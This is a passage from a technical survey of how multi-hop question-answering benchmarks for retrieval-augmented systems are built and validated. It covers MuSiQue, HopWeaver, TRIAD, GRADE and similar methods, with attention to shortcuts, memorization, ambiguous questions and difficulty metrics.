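| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe probe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Without seeing the question, a model got an answer score of 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. Yes/no answers, which make up 31% of that set, probably raised the answer score. The high F1 suggests that the gold paragraphs stood out from the distractors. On MuSiQue, the same kind of model identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 0.0.

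People outscored the best model by 28 points on MuSiQue but by only 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When models also had to label the answerable and unanswerable versions of each MuSiQue question correctly, the one-paragraph model's test score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset without some of the steps. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model's F1 rose from 32.0 to 59.2. When they split the questions randomly into training and test sets, it rose to 85.1, so preventing memorization mattered more than filtering.

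Newer models no longer trail the crowd workers by a wide margin. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, gave 790 MuSiQue questions and their paragraphs to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, which answered between 86% and 89% correctly. The comparison is rough because accuracy and F1 are different measures.

MuSiQue is harder when a system has to find the paragraphs itself. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) presents a system that splits a question into smaller ones whenever a search fails to answer it. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system reached an F1 of 57.2 when it searched 11,656 passages and 50.6 when it searched 139,416. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports lower scores for a search agent with 7 billion parameters, though it measures exact match rather than F1.

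If a system works through every step, the kth root of its score on k-hop questions gives a rough estimate of p:

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Estimates of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model, 2022 | 57.9 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.73 |
| Single-pass model, 2022 | about 42 | about 42 | about 42 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.81 |
| Hi-Q, 2026 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 |
| 7-billion-parameter search agent, 2026 | 40 | 22 | 10 | 0.63, 0.60, 0.56 |

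These estimates are approximate because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, but Hi-Q's scores are close to those in the example with p = 0.8. The single-pass model, which read all the paragraphs and answered at once, scored about the same for every question length. A model using a shortcut would be expected to show this pattern, although the longer questions may also have had easier steps.

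Finding evidence was the search agent's main difficulty. *Knowing When to Ask* examines 100 errors. In 48 of them, the agent wrote a reasonable query but the retriever returned an unhelpful passage. In 19, the agent had the right facts but still gave the wrong answer.

### Errors in the parts

A composed question is sound only if every part is sound. In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) found that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions with a simple chain of steps (15%) had a link that no document supported. If errors are independent, an error rate of just over 6% per link would explain this, and the same rate would affect about 12% of two-hop questions and 23% of four-hop questions. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 95 of 6,785 questions (1.4%) had an unsupported link. This is far below the 8% mismatch rate that Ho and colleagues found by hand, so the automatic check may have missed cases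 where the right names appear without the right relation.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the text a system had retrieved contained the fact needed at each step. At 27% of the steps in MuSiQue's validation set, the system had retrieved the gold paragraph but the judge could not find the fact. A narrower count, based on what the system retrieved for each step separately, gives about 9%. Mo and colleagues attribute the missing facts to the paragraphs, but 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions are in shorthand, such as "Green >> performer", and some facts may have seemed missing because the judge received a poor translation of the shorthand.

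MuSiQue at least starts from answers that came with published datasets. If a model answers the sub-questions instead, its mistakes also enter the answer key. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, prove that the error rate of composed answers is at most

e_1 + e_2 + … + e_m + s,

where e_i is the error rate at step i and s is the rate at which the composed answer would be wrong even if every step were right. They had models answer MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next question. In the first round, the final answers were right 45% of the time for a model with 2 billion parameters and 65% for one with 9 billion. These models are small, and a stronger one would do better, but a test writer would still have to check its answers.

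### Unnatural and ambiguous wording

Each extra hop adds a clause to the question. Kim and colleagues use a MuSiQue question about when "the battle of the birthplace of the performer of III" started. Few people would ask this, and a reader may not realize that *III* is an album. A system that fails on such a question may do better on the questions its users ask.

Composition can also change the meaning of a phrase. The Malakoff question in the table above refers to the French as the people who captured Malakoff, a fortress that French soldiers took in 1855. It then asks when these people came to the Caribbean, and the answer key gives 1625. The word "French" links the two sub-questions, but the colonists of 1625 did not capture Malakoff.

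Questions with more hops seem more likely to be ambiguous. *MARCH* (2025) used a group of language models to classify questions from MuSiQue's training set as ambiguous or unambiguous. In samples of 1,000, the ambiguous questions had 2.44 hops on average and the unambiguous ones 2.07. Rules like those of Ho and colleagues avoid some awkward wording by replacing two relations with one familiar word, but only where such a word exists.

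### A filter that goes out of date

The MuSiQue condition depends on the model M, so a question can meet it for one model and fail it for another. Trivedi and colleagues reran the filter with models trained on the finished dataset. Only 79.0% of the second questions in the validation set and 87.7% of the first questions passed, although all of them had passed before.

Newer models have also memorized far more of Wikipedia. In 2022, a model given only the question scored an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue. In the same kind of closed-book test, run by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 and GPT-5 scored 37.6. When GPT-5 wrote the search queries for Hi-Q, it often supplied bridge entities that the retriever had never found.

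Tao and colleagues tested how much the evidence still matters by removing one gold paragraph at a time. The three models' average accuracy fell only from 87% to 65%, while removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference. When a model had answered correctly with all the paragraphs, removing a gold paragraph made it fail in 27% of cases for MuSiQue, compared with 17% for both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue is still the best of the three by this measure, but a model can usually answer its questions correctly without any one of the gold paragraphs.

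Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions with invented names and added complete false paths. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, now in the Harbor Museum, while Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, now in the West Museum. A question about the son's manuscript has two plausible answers, and only the family relationship shows which is right. On the rebuilt questions, removing a gold fact prevented a correct answer in 94% of cases. With all the evidence, the models still answered between 69% and 84% of the questions correctly.

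They tested the changes separately on 73 questions. Invented names and rewritten evidence raised the figure from 23% to 58%, and adding the false paths raised it to 91%. Memory therefore probably explains much of the problem, but not all. Even with invented names, models often found the answer without one of the facts when the text contained no competing answer. The invented names may themselves have helped the models, because the surrounding paragraphs kept their real names.

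## Generating multi-hop questions directly from documents

MuSiQue's method needs single-hop questions that already have answers and evidence. Researchers have published several sets of such questions for Wikipedia, but a law firm's files come with none. Newer methods therefore start from the documents and use a language model to write the questions.

The question writer needs documents that have something in common but each contain a fact the other lacks. Two documents chosen at random usually have nothing in common, while two that a search engine rates as very similar may repeat each other. Checking every pair takes a lot of work, since even the 609 articles in MultiHop-RAG form 185,136 pairs. The question writer then has to identify what links the chosen documents and write a question that requires both. A bridge question also has to leave the link unnamed, because a system given the name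 can find the second document without the first.

### Grouping claims from news articles

To build MultiHop-RAG, Tang and Yang downloaded English-language news articles and kept those with at least 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A small language model picked out sentences that state facts or opinions. Tang and Yang then dropped articles whose sentences shared no keywords with other articles, which left 609.

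Sentences from the news often make little sense on their own, for example because "he" refers to someone named earlier. Tang and Yang therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each sentence as a claim with full names and label the claim with an entity and a topic. A separate program checked that the claim matched the original sentence. Tang and Yang then put claims with the same entity or topic into groups of two to four, and GPT-4 wrote questions from each group.

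In one example, a sentence from *Fortune* says US Federal Reserve officials had to raise interest rates after years of booming home prices. A sentence from *The Sydney Morning Herald* says the Fed will base future decisions on incoming data. GPT-4 gave the two claims different topics but the same entity, "Federal Reserve", so they went into one group. The resulting question, whose answer is yes, asks whether the *Fortune* article presents the rate rises as a response to past conditions while the *Herald* article ties future decisions to new data.

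Answering this question requires both articles, but a system doesn't need either one to find or interpret the other. The question names the Fed and both publications and restates both claims, so a single search could find both articles, and the system can check each claim separately.

The claims that a question combines can also be barely related. Another question asks whether a report on Nike's net income and a report on the yield of ten-year US government bonds both described a decrease. Net income fell from $1.47 billion to $1.45 billion and the yield fell from 4.80% to 4.73%, but a user is unlikely to ask this question.

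For inference questions, Tang and Yang told GPT-4 to write a question whose answer is the shared entity and which no single claim can answer. The second requirement is hard to meet because every claim in the group describes the answer, so one sufficiently specific claim gives it away, as in the YouTube example. This method also can't produce a chain like the one in the *Cast Away* question, because the entity that links the claims is the answer.

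Tang and Yang reviewed a sample of the 2,556 questions by hand. They also had GPT-4 check that each question used all the evidence, that the evidence was enough to answer it, that the answer was a single word or entity, and that the question fit its type. None of these checks tests whether less evidence would also be enough, which helps explain why disconnected reasoning works so well on this set.

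### Searching for a second document

HopWeaver starts from one document and searches for another that complements it. Shen and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia articles of up to 4,096 words. The program picks an article at random, and a language model chooses a passage and a bridge entity within it. The entity can't be the article's title, and it should have many connections to other things and be likely to appear in several documents. The model then writes a search query for information about the entity that the first article lacks.

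The search returns a list of candidates, from which the program selects one document at a time. It always takes the candidate d with the highest score:

score(d) = 0.87 × sim(d, query) − 0.03 × sim(d, source) − 0.10 × max sim(d, s)

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and the maximum is over the documents s that the program has already selected. The first term raises a candidate's score for relevance to the query. The other two lower it for similarity to the source document or to a document already selected. Shen and colleagues chose the three weights after preliminary experiments.

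Suppose that the source is the article on Tom Hanks, the bridge entity is *Cast Away*, and the program has already selected a list of awards that Hanks has won. With invented similarities, two candidates might compare as follows:

| | List of Hanks's films | Article on *Cast Away* |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the query | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Similarity to the source | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Similarity to the list of awards | 0.70 | 0.40 |
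| Score | 0.696 − 0.027 − 0.070 = 0.599 | 0.679 − 0.015 − 0.040 = 0.624 |

The list of films matches the query slightly better, but the article on *Cast Away* scores higher overall, mainly because it has less in common with the list of awards. Without the last term, the list of films would score higher, 0.669 to 0.664, even though it largely repeats the source. Because the weight is only 0.03, a lead of 0.035 in relevance would cancel out even the difference between a similarity to the source of 0 and one of 1. The formula therefore does little to exclude documents that repeat the source, and later steps have to remove most of them.

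A second model, the reranker, then puts the candidates in a new order. To train it, Shen and colleagues had a language model try to write linked questions from the source and each of many candidates. A candidate became a positive example if the attempt succeeded and a negative example if it failed. Each training group has one positive document d⁺ and several negative ones. If f(e, d) is the reranker's score for document d and bridge entity e, training minimizes the average over all groups of

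−log [ exp f(e, d⁺) / Σ exp f(e, d) ],

where the sum is over every document in the group. The value is close to 0 only when the positive document scores well above all the others. For example, if the positive document scores 2 and two negative ones score 1 and 0, the value is 0.41. Raising the positive document's score to 4 reduces it to 0.07.

Shen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the second document:

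| Method | Documents that led to a valid question | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity only | 70.1% | 1.59 |
| With penalties for similar documents | 70.9% | 1.62 |
| With penalties and a standard reranker | 74.0% | 1.32 |
| With penalties and the specially trained reranker | 75.3% | 1.17 |

The penalties made almost no difference, as their small weights suggest. The standard reranker accounts for most of the improvement in the success rate. The last 1.3 points could be due to chance unless the test covered thousands of documents, though the number of attempts also fell. The reranker learned to identify documents from which a language model can write linked questions, but not whether a system could answer those questions by a shortcut.

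### Fusing two sub-questions

Given both documents, the question writer produces two sub-questions. The first is about the source document, and its answer is the bridge entity. The second names the bridge entity and asks for something that only the other document contains. The model then combines them into one question without naming the bridge entity.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, the source document, about the diaphragm, describes how the edges of the two crura, which attach the diaphragm to the spine, meet to form an arch called the median arcuate ligament. The second document is about a condition in which this ligament compresses other tissue. The fused question asks which medical condition results from compression by the structure that forms where the edges of the crura meet, and the answer is median arcuate ligament syndrome.

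This question has two weaknesses. The answer contains the name of the bridge entity, so a system that has found the ligament can guess the rest by adding "syndrome". An article on the syndrome may also describe how the ligament forms, and then a system doesn't need the source document.

To prevent the second weakness, HopWeaver has a rule that no single document may connect the two ends of the chain. A related rule requires each of the two facts to appear in exactly one document in the collection. Fully enforcing these rules would require searching the whole collection. The prompts that Shen and colleagues published give the model only the two chosen documents, so the model would probably miss a third document that contains the whole chain.

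If the model finds no valid connection or can't fuse the sub-questions, HopWeaver tries the next document on its list. Each fused question goes to a polisher, another language model that can accept, reword, restructure or reject it.

To find out where attempts fail, Shen and colleagues ran HopWeaver with Gemini 2.5 Flash until it had produced 100 bridge questions:

| Stage | Failures | Reported rate |
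|---|---|---|
| Writing the sub-questions | 29 | 22.3% |
| Fusing them | 4 | 3.1% |
| Polishing | 4 | 3.1% |

The rates imply 130 attempts, but the successes and failures add up to 137, which would make the first rate 21%. Either way, most failures occurred because the model couldn't connect the two documents, and HopWeaver detected this before any fusing or polishing. Each question took an average of 7.6 language model calls, including retries.

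Polishing helped most when the question writer was weak. Five LLM judges decided whether each bridge question was truly multi-hop and rated its quality from 1 to 5:

| Question writer | Multi-hop before polishing | Multi-hop after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 96.4% | 4.26 | 4.27 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6% | 98.9% | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 4.03 | 4.09 |
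| GLM-4-9B | 84.5% | 89.8% | 3.71 | 3.87 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that polishing lets a small model produce good questions, but the polisher was DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger than GLM-4-9B and could rewrite both a question and its answer. The gain may come largely from the stronger model's rewriting, so an organization that can run only small models shouldn't expect the same benefit.

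HopWeaver can also extend a chain by using the second document as the source for another round. In the one example Shen and colleagues give, the first document mentions a tribute album that Didier Lockwood recorded in 2000 for Stéphane Grappelli. The second names a quintet that Grappelli co-founded, and the third names La Grosse Pomme, the Montmartre nightclub where the quintet played in 1937. The final question mentions the district, the year and a jazz quintet. A search for those details might find the third document directly, so the extra hop may not make the question harder.

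### Finding things to compare

A comparison question needs two documents that give the same kind of fact about two similar things, but the documents don't have to be connected. HopWeaver again picks an article at random, and a language model identifies the article's subject and three to five facts about that subject, such as a date of birth or a population.

Another model then rates, from 1 to 5, how concrete the subject is and how easy each fact is to compare. "Paris" would get a 5 as a subject and "democracy" a 2. An exact date would get a 5 as a fact and "before the 1960s" a 2. HopWeaver keeps only subjects that score 5 and facts that score at least 4.

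Next, the model looks for something to compare with the subject. If it can confidently name a suitable match, it writes a query to look up a particular fact about it. Otherwise, it writes three different queries for things of the same type. It then searches the results for a fact that both documents give, and writes the question and its answer.

HopWeaver started from an article on the Hungarian composer Mihály Mosonyi, born in September 1815, found another document that gave Franz Liszt's birth date as October 1811, and generated a question about which of them was born first. The document on Liszt seems to be a page about a place, since it describes the composer as "born here". Liszt's own article surely gives the date too, but when Shen and colleagues test retrievers, they give credit only for the exact documents that HopWeaver used. A retriever that returned the articles on both composers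 would therefore get a recall of only 0.5, even though those articles contain everything needed to answer the question.

HopWeaver failed 11 times while producing 100 successful comparison questions, compared with 37 times for bridge questions. Of the 11 failures, 7 were subjects or sets of facts rejected as unsuitable, 2 were failures to find a comparable fact, and 2 were questions rejected during polishing.

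### Using a RAG system's own database

TRIAD, Brehme and Jatowt's method, starts from the embedding database that a RAG system already searches. It picks a chunk and retrieves the chunks with the most similar embeddings. A language model lists the people, places, organizations and other named things in each chunk and looks for one that they all share. If there is none, TRIAD moves on to another chunk, retrieves its neighbors and searches their text for the names the model suggested. The collection needs no further preparation.

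The question writer receives the chunks, the shared name and a question type. For most types, the question must include enough names for a retriever to find the evidence. Composition questions, which require sequential retrieval, must omit the bridge entity. One such question is which company produced the science fiction film that Bonnie MacBird originally wrote, and the answer is Walt Disney Productions.

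Every question then goes through two checks. In the first, a language model judges whether the question makes sense without the chunks, whether the chunks support the answer, whether only one answer is possible, and whether the question needs more than one chunk. In the second, a model receives the question with one chunk at a time and decides whether that chunk is enough to answer it. If any chunk is enough, TRIAD rejects the question. The question writer gets the reasons for a rejection and can revise the question once before TRIAD discards it.

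Of the 703 drafts generated from HotpotQA's source text, 481 (68%) passed these checks. Of the 723 generated from MuSiQue's source text, 478 (66%) passed. The first check caused most of the rejections in both cases.

Brehme and Jatowt give an example in which the question writer had one chunk about the Romanian Raven Shepherd Dog and one about the Tsigai, a breed of sheep:

| Step | Text or decision |
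|---|---|
| Draft | Which of the two breeds is "explicitly stated in the provided text" as coming from Asia Minor? |
| Reasons for rejection | The question refers to a text that a RAG system hasn't seen, and the chunks give an origin only for the Tsigai. |
| Suggested change | Ask where the Tsigai originated. |
| Revised question | Which of the two breeds is "explicitly identified as the leading breed in Moldova"? |

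The suggested change would have produced a single-hop question. The question writer didn't follow the suggestion, and its revised question no longer refers to a text that the system can't see. But if one chunk identifies the Tsigai as the leading breed in Moldova, a system can answer without reading about the dog. HotpotQA's question about which of two writers was from England has the same flaw.

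The second check may let such questions through because Brehme and Jatowt tell the model to answer "no" whenever it is unsure whether a chunk is enough. A "no" means that the chunk alone is not enough, so this check tends to accept doubtful questions as multi-hop. The first check has the opposite rule and treats doubtful questions as single-hop, but the model sees all the chunks together, which may make it harder to notice that one of them is enough.

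Neither check catches every redundant clue. One of TRIAD's sample questions asks who rules as king of the gods to whom doves brought ambrosia. "King of the gods" is enough to guess the answer, Zeus.

After accepting a question, TRIAD retrieves chunks similar to those used to write it, and a language model labels each as relevant or not. Irrelevant chunks can serve as distractors. Identifying more relevant chunks reduces the problem in the Liszt example, because a retriever can get credit for finding a useful chunk that wasn't used to write the question. Brehme and Jatowt also use the number of relevant chunks to estimate difficulty, assuming that a question is harder when fewer chunks help answer it.

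A search that finds one of two chunks with similar embeddings is likely to find the other as well, so a question built from them may not require the two searches it is supposed to. Brehme and Jatowt acknowledge that this probably makes the evidence for their questions easier to retrieve. Their standard retriever found 91% of the gold evidence for TRIAD's questions on the HotpotQA text, compared with 19% for HotpotQA's own questions. HopWeaver's search for a bridge entity can reach documents that are less alike, although its formula does little to favor them.

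### Tools that aim for variety

Generated questions can be sound but monotonous. A language model given the same instructions for every document tends to write long, formal questions with similar openings, while real users also type keywords, make spelling mistakes and ask about basics. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataMorgana, a tool that addresses this by varying the instructions.

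With DataMorgana, a developer describes types of users and questions in ordinary language and sets how often each should appear. For a health service, the users might be patients, doctors, researchers and public health officials. For each question, DataMorgana draws one option from every category, so the result might be a short keyword search by a patient. It also draws a document at random. The language model writes three questions with answers, a filter removes those that don't meet the instructions or match the document, and DataMorgana keeps one of the rest.

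Filice and colleagues tested this on 147 research papers about coronaviruses. With fixed instructions, 92% of the questions shared a run of four words with another question, compared with 37% when they used DataMorgana. In *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) later tested DataMorgana on private data from two government RAG systems as well.

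DataMorgana originally drew one document per question, so it wasn't designed to write multi-hop questions. For a 2025 competition between RAG systems, *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) added a way to find a second document. A language model reads the first document and writes three questions that the document only partly answers, each with a search query for the missing information. Each query returns five documents, and the model picks the one that best complements the first, or none if all are unsuitable.

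This resembles HopWeaver's search, except that the model writes trial questions before it looks for the second document. Carmel and colleagues used it for comparison questions and for questions about two aspects of one subject, such as the benefits and risks of AI in medical diagnosis. Both kinds name their subjects, so a system can retrieve the documents in parallel. Only 137 of the 895 questions in the set draw on two documents, and none of them was designed as a bridge question.

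Ragas' *Testset Generation for RAG*, the guide to a popular evaluation toolkit, describes a generator that links chunks before it writes any questions. Ragas splits the documents into chunks and extracts the names and key phrases from each. It can then connect two chunks according to the overlap between their sets of names, A and B:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two chunks is the number of names they share divided by the total number of distinct names across the two. If one chunk has four names, another has five, and they share two, the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. To write a multi-hop question, Ragas picks connected chunks and combines them with a question length, a style and a type of user.

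Like DataMorgana, Ragas can produce both factual and open-ended questions. One of its open-ended multi-hop examples is how theories of relativity have changed since Einstein's original publication. Users may well ask such questions, but there is no short answer to score against. The connections between chunks are also loose. Two chunks that both mention Einstein might complement each other, repeat each other or concern unrelated parts of his life, and the overlap in names doesn't distinguish between these cases.

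## Using graphs and trees of facts to control difficulty

A knowledge graph represents entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Each edge and its two nodes form a triple. A path of k connected edges can become a k-hop question, so a test writer can choose the number of hops in advance. 2WikiMultiHopQA takes its paths from Wikidata, but the owner of a private collection first has to extract a graph from the documents.

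### From text to a three-hop question

In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) built a graph from the introductions of chemistry preprints. They cut the text into chunks of up to 128 words and used a model trained on chemical text to find the names of substances. GPT-4o then removed vague terms such as "solvent", standardized the names (so that "MeOH" became "methanol") and listed the relations between the substances in each chunk. The graph has 14,523 nodes but only 13,419 edges, and it is split into 4,684 pieces with no paths between them.

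A program then picks a path at random, with each edge from a different text. A language model writes a single-hop question for each triple, always asking for the entity that comes first. The prompt for combining these questions contains an example with three hops:

| Triple | Single-hop question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (methane, is oxidized to form, carbon dioxide) | What is oxidized to form carbon dioxide? | Methane |
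| (carbon dioxide, is used in, photosynthesis) | What is used in photosynthesis? | Carbon dioxide |
| (photosynthesis, produces, oxygen) | What produces oxygen? | Photosynthesis |

The model works from the bottom row up. It replaces "photosynthesis" in the middle question with "a process that produces oxygen", and then replaces "carbon dioxide" in the top question with "a substance used in a process that produces oxygen". The finished question asks what is oxidized to form a substance used in a process that produces oxygen.

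The intended answer is methane, but hydrogen also fits, because it oxidizes to water, which plants also use in photosynthesis. All three triples are true, but several things can have the same relation to oxygen or carbon dioxide. Extra hops multiply the possibilities, so if two things fit at each of three steps, up to eight chains satisfy the question.

Chemists who reviewed 120 of the finished questions approved 90% of them, up from 5% before Khodadad and colleagues revised the method in response to expert feedback. The chemists rejected the other 12 mostly because more than one answer was valid.

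To make an answer unique, the question writer can add a description from the source text or a reference work, but this can also remove a hop. For example, one question is about a process that uses formic acid. Instead of naming the acid, the question describes it both as a product of carbon dioxide and as "the simplest carboxylic acid". The second description is enough to identify it, so a system doesn't need the document about carbon dioxide.

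### Restoring missing links

In *GRADE*, Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) built graphs from news articles about sports, health and science published between July 2024 and April 2025. A language model rewrote factual sentences as standalone claims, as in MultiHop-RAG, and then turned the claims into triples.

If one article has "USA" and another has "United States", a program that matches names exactly creates two nodes, which breaks any path that should pass through the country. But merging all names with similar meanings would combine some that should stay separate. For example, "the Biden administration" and "the U.S. government" may refer to the same thing in one set of articles but not in another.

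Lee and colleagues therefore grouped similar claims and had a language model compare the names within each group. GRADE merges two names if they always mean the same thing. If they mean the same thing only in context, it keeps both nodes but gives each the edges from that group of claims.

In health, 51% of two-hop questions and 74% of five-hop questions depended on at least one restored link. In sports, the figures were 20% and 37%. Longer paths have more places where names may differ, so errors in matching names are also more likely to affect them.

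Correctly matched names don't guarantee a sound question. In one example, GRADE matches "bird flu (H5N1)" with "H5N1 virus". In one triple, human spillover cases "will persist" bird flu, and in the other, the virus "indicates" a potential reduction in its lethality. The extraction seems to have garbled both relations. The resulting question asks what the persistence of human cases indicates about the lethality of bird flu, although neither triple connects the two. The answer, a potential reduction, is also easy to guess.

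Another question asks what condition the actor Matthew Perry experienced because of elevated ketamine levels in his blood. The path has two edges, one from Perry to the ketamine levels and one from the ketamine levels to respiratory depression. But the question names both Perry and the ketamine, so a system can search for the answer directly. GRADE's instructions for writing questions require clear references to the entities on the path but don't require hiding the intermediate ones. GRADE's hop count is therefore the length of the path, which may be greater than the number of steps a system needs.

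Extraction also misses facts. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four extraction methods on 106 documents, each with 15 facts that people had verified. Their own method recovered 71% of the facts, and the others recovered 29% to 66%. A missing fact can hide a second answer. If the graph contains methane's oxidation to carbon dioxide but not ethanol's, a program that checks the graph will find only one answer even though the documents support two.

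### GRADE's difficulty matrix

GRADE measures difficulty in two ways. One is the number of hops, from two to five. The other is the distance in meaning between the question and its evidence:

D_r(q) = 1 − min s(q, c_i)

Here q is the question, c_i is a chunk that supports the answer, and s is the similarity between the embeddings of q and c_i. The minimum is over all the supporting chunks. If three chunks support the answer and their similarities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, D_r is 0.8. Using the average similarity would give 0.5 and hide the one chunk that a search is likely to miss, even though missing it is enough to break the chain.

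Lee and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by D_r. With four hop counts, this gives a matrix of 16 cells. Each collection has about 200 questions per hop count, or an average of 50 per cell. The system they tested searched once, retrieved ten chunks and gave them to one of three OpenAI models from 2024. These were the error rates in the easiest and hardest corners of the matrix:

| Collection | Model | Two hops, closest evidence | Five hops, most distant evidence |
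|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | o1-mini | 24.1% | 57.1% |
| Health | o1-mini | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| Science | o1-mini | 22.6% | 50.4% |
| Science | GPT-4o | 30.6% | 47.4% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 55.6% |

Error rates generally rose along the diagonal between these corners, though some cells off the diagonal didn't fit the pattern. With 50 questions, chance can move an error rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The gaps in sports and health are too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the 17-point gap for GPT-4o in science.

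The reported correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only four points. For all six matrices in sports and health, the correlation along the diagonal was above 0.9, but four points with no real relationship produce a correlation that high about one time in 20. When Lee and colleagues held the number of hops fixed, the correlation between D_r and performance averaged between 0.63 and 0.88, depending on the model and collection. With four points, chance produces a correlation above 0.6 one time in five.

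How well D_r predicts failures also depends on the kind of retriever. An embedding search, almost by definition, ranks a chunk low when its embedding is far from the question's. D_r should therefore predict failures in a system that searches once, but it may not in an agentic system, which can search again with a name it has just found. GRADE's experiments don't include an agentic system.

### MHTS and its tree of claims

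Some of the same researchers also combined hops and similarity into a single score. In *MHTS*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) split Charles Dickens's novel *David Copperfield* into 505 chunks. A language model extracts claims from each chunk, and a program groups claims with similar embeddings. The model then writes new claims that each combine several from a group. Repeating the grouping and combining builds a tree with the chunks at the bottom and increasingly complex claims above.

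MHTS treats a combined claim as the core of an answer and has the model write a question that leads to it. The model then expands the claim into a full answer, using up to three chunks linked to the claim and three that a search finds for the question. The difficulty score is

D = h − λs.

Here h is the number of hops, which MHTS counts by having a model split the claim into separate pieces of evidence, s is the average similarity between the question and the supporting chunks, and λ is the weight on similarity, normally 1. A question with two hops and a similarity of 0.3 scores 1.7, and one with three hops and a similarity of 0.8 scores 2.2. Since s nearly always lies between 0 and 1, it hardly ever changes the order of questions with different numbers of hops, even when the question with fewer hops has much more obscure evidence.

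To test the score, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the MHTS answers with those of a RAG system. The MHTS answers' win rate had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of hops and 0.99 with D. The difference may come from how they grouped the questions. For hops, they used 100 questions at each level from one to four, but only 41 at five and 9 at six. For D, they used equal groups of 90, which would make the trend smoother even if similarity added nothing.

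The win rate doesn't measure errors either, because GPT-4o judged which answer was more comprehensive, diverse and helpful to the reader's understanding, not which was correct. The MHTS answer drew on up to six chunks, including the ones behind the claim, while the RAG system had three. A claim that combines more evidence naturally produces a more comprehensive answer, so the MHTS answer could win more often at higher difficulty even if the RAG system didn't make more mistakes.

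Lee and colleagues present one published example as a failure of the RAG system, although the system's answer is correct and the MHTS answer key is wrong. The question asks where the narrator walked back to after breakfast on the Heath. The RAG system answers Doctors' Commons, as in the novel, while the MHTS answer gives no destination and moves the breakfast to "the shore". All of these results come from one novel and one RAG system, so the correlation of 0.99 may not hold for other documents or better retrievers.

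### Growing a chain from documents with images

Company reports and technical standards often put essential information in charts and tables, which a graph built from sentences leaves out. *MiRAGE* (Sahu, Chilukuri and Hetrich, 2026) uses several language model agents to write questions about such documents. One agent describes each image in words, and another divides the text into chunks. A third infers the field and a suitable expert role, such as financial reporting analyst, from the main topics in the collection.

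MiRAGE starts from one chunk instead of building a graph. An agent looks for anything the chunk leaves unexplained, such as an undefined term or a reference to a missing figure. It writes search queries to fill these gaps, checks whether each result helps or is at least related, and repeats this until nothing is missing or it reaches a limit. Other agents then write questions from the collected chunks, check the questions and merge duplicates.

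Sahu and colleagues generated about 1,000 questions for each of four collections, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with GPT-5 Mini. A language model estimated that the questions about financial reports, vehicle regulations and biology papers needed an average of 2.35 to 2.84 hops. The questions about newspaper opinion pieces needed only 1.10 to 1.25, so most were presumably single-hop. The searches for missing information found little in that collection. GRADE gets longer chains from news because it connects separate facts across articles, even when no article leaves anything unexplained.

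Few of the questions required images. In finance, 84 of 1,093 questions combined text with images or other visual material. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the written descriptions made the images partly redundant.

They also tested the system on 2 of the 14 financial reports, removing one component at a time. Without the agent that checks questions and answers, the score for faithfulness to the source fell from 0.97 to 0.74. The question writer often invented relationships between unconnected figures, apparently because it had been told to write complex questions. The checking agent checks whether the supplied chunks are necessary at all, but not whether one of them would be enough.

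Without the field and expert role, the difficulty score fell from 0.85 to 0.52, although the average number of hops fell only from 1.92 to 1.81. A language model assigned these scores, and Sahu and colleagues didn't run any RAG systems on the questions, so it is unclear whether questions that sound more expert are also harder to answer.

### Using recent papers to limit memorization

Lin and colleagues show how quickly models can learn the answers to a test. They had language models answer film questions, without documents, from a test that other researchers had written in March 2024. Qwen2-72B, whose training data ended in June 2023, got 24% right. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with training data up to mid-2024, got 44%.

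Lin and colleagues' own method, HybridRAG-Bench, lets a tester choose a subject and a range of dates, then builds a graph from preprints of that period. A language model receives a path through the graph and the text behind each edge, then writes a question and answer, or declines if the evidence is inadequate. Lin and colleagues generated 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics. Human reviewers judged 92% of 300 sampled answers correct. Most of the errors were questions that were ambiguous or had several answers.

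The questions are of six types. The following scores are for Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the three subjects:

| Question type | Closed-book | Standard RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 20% | 52% |
| Single-hop with a condition, such as a date | 19% | 68% |
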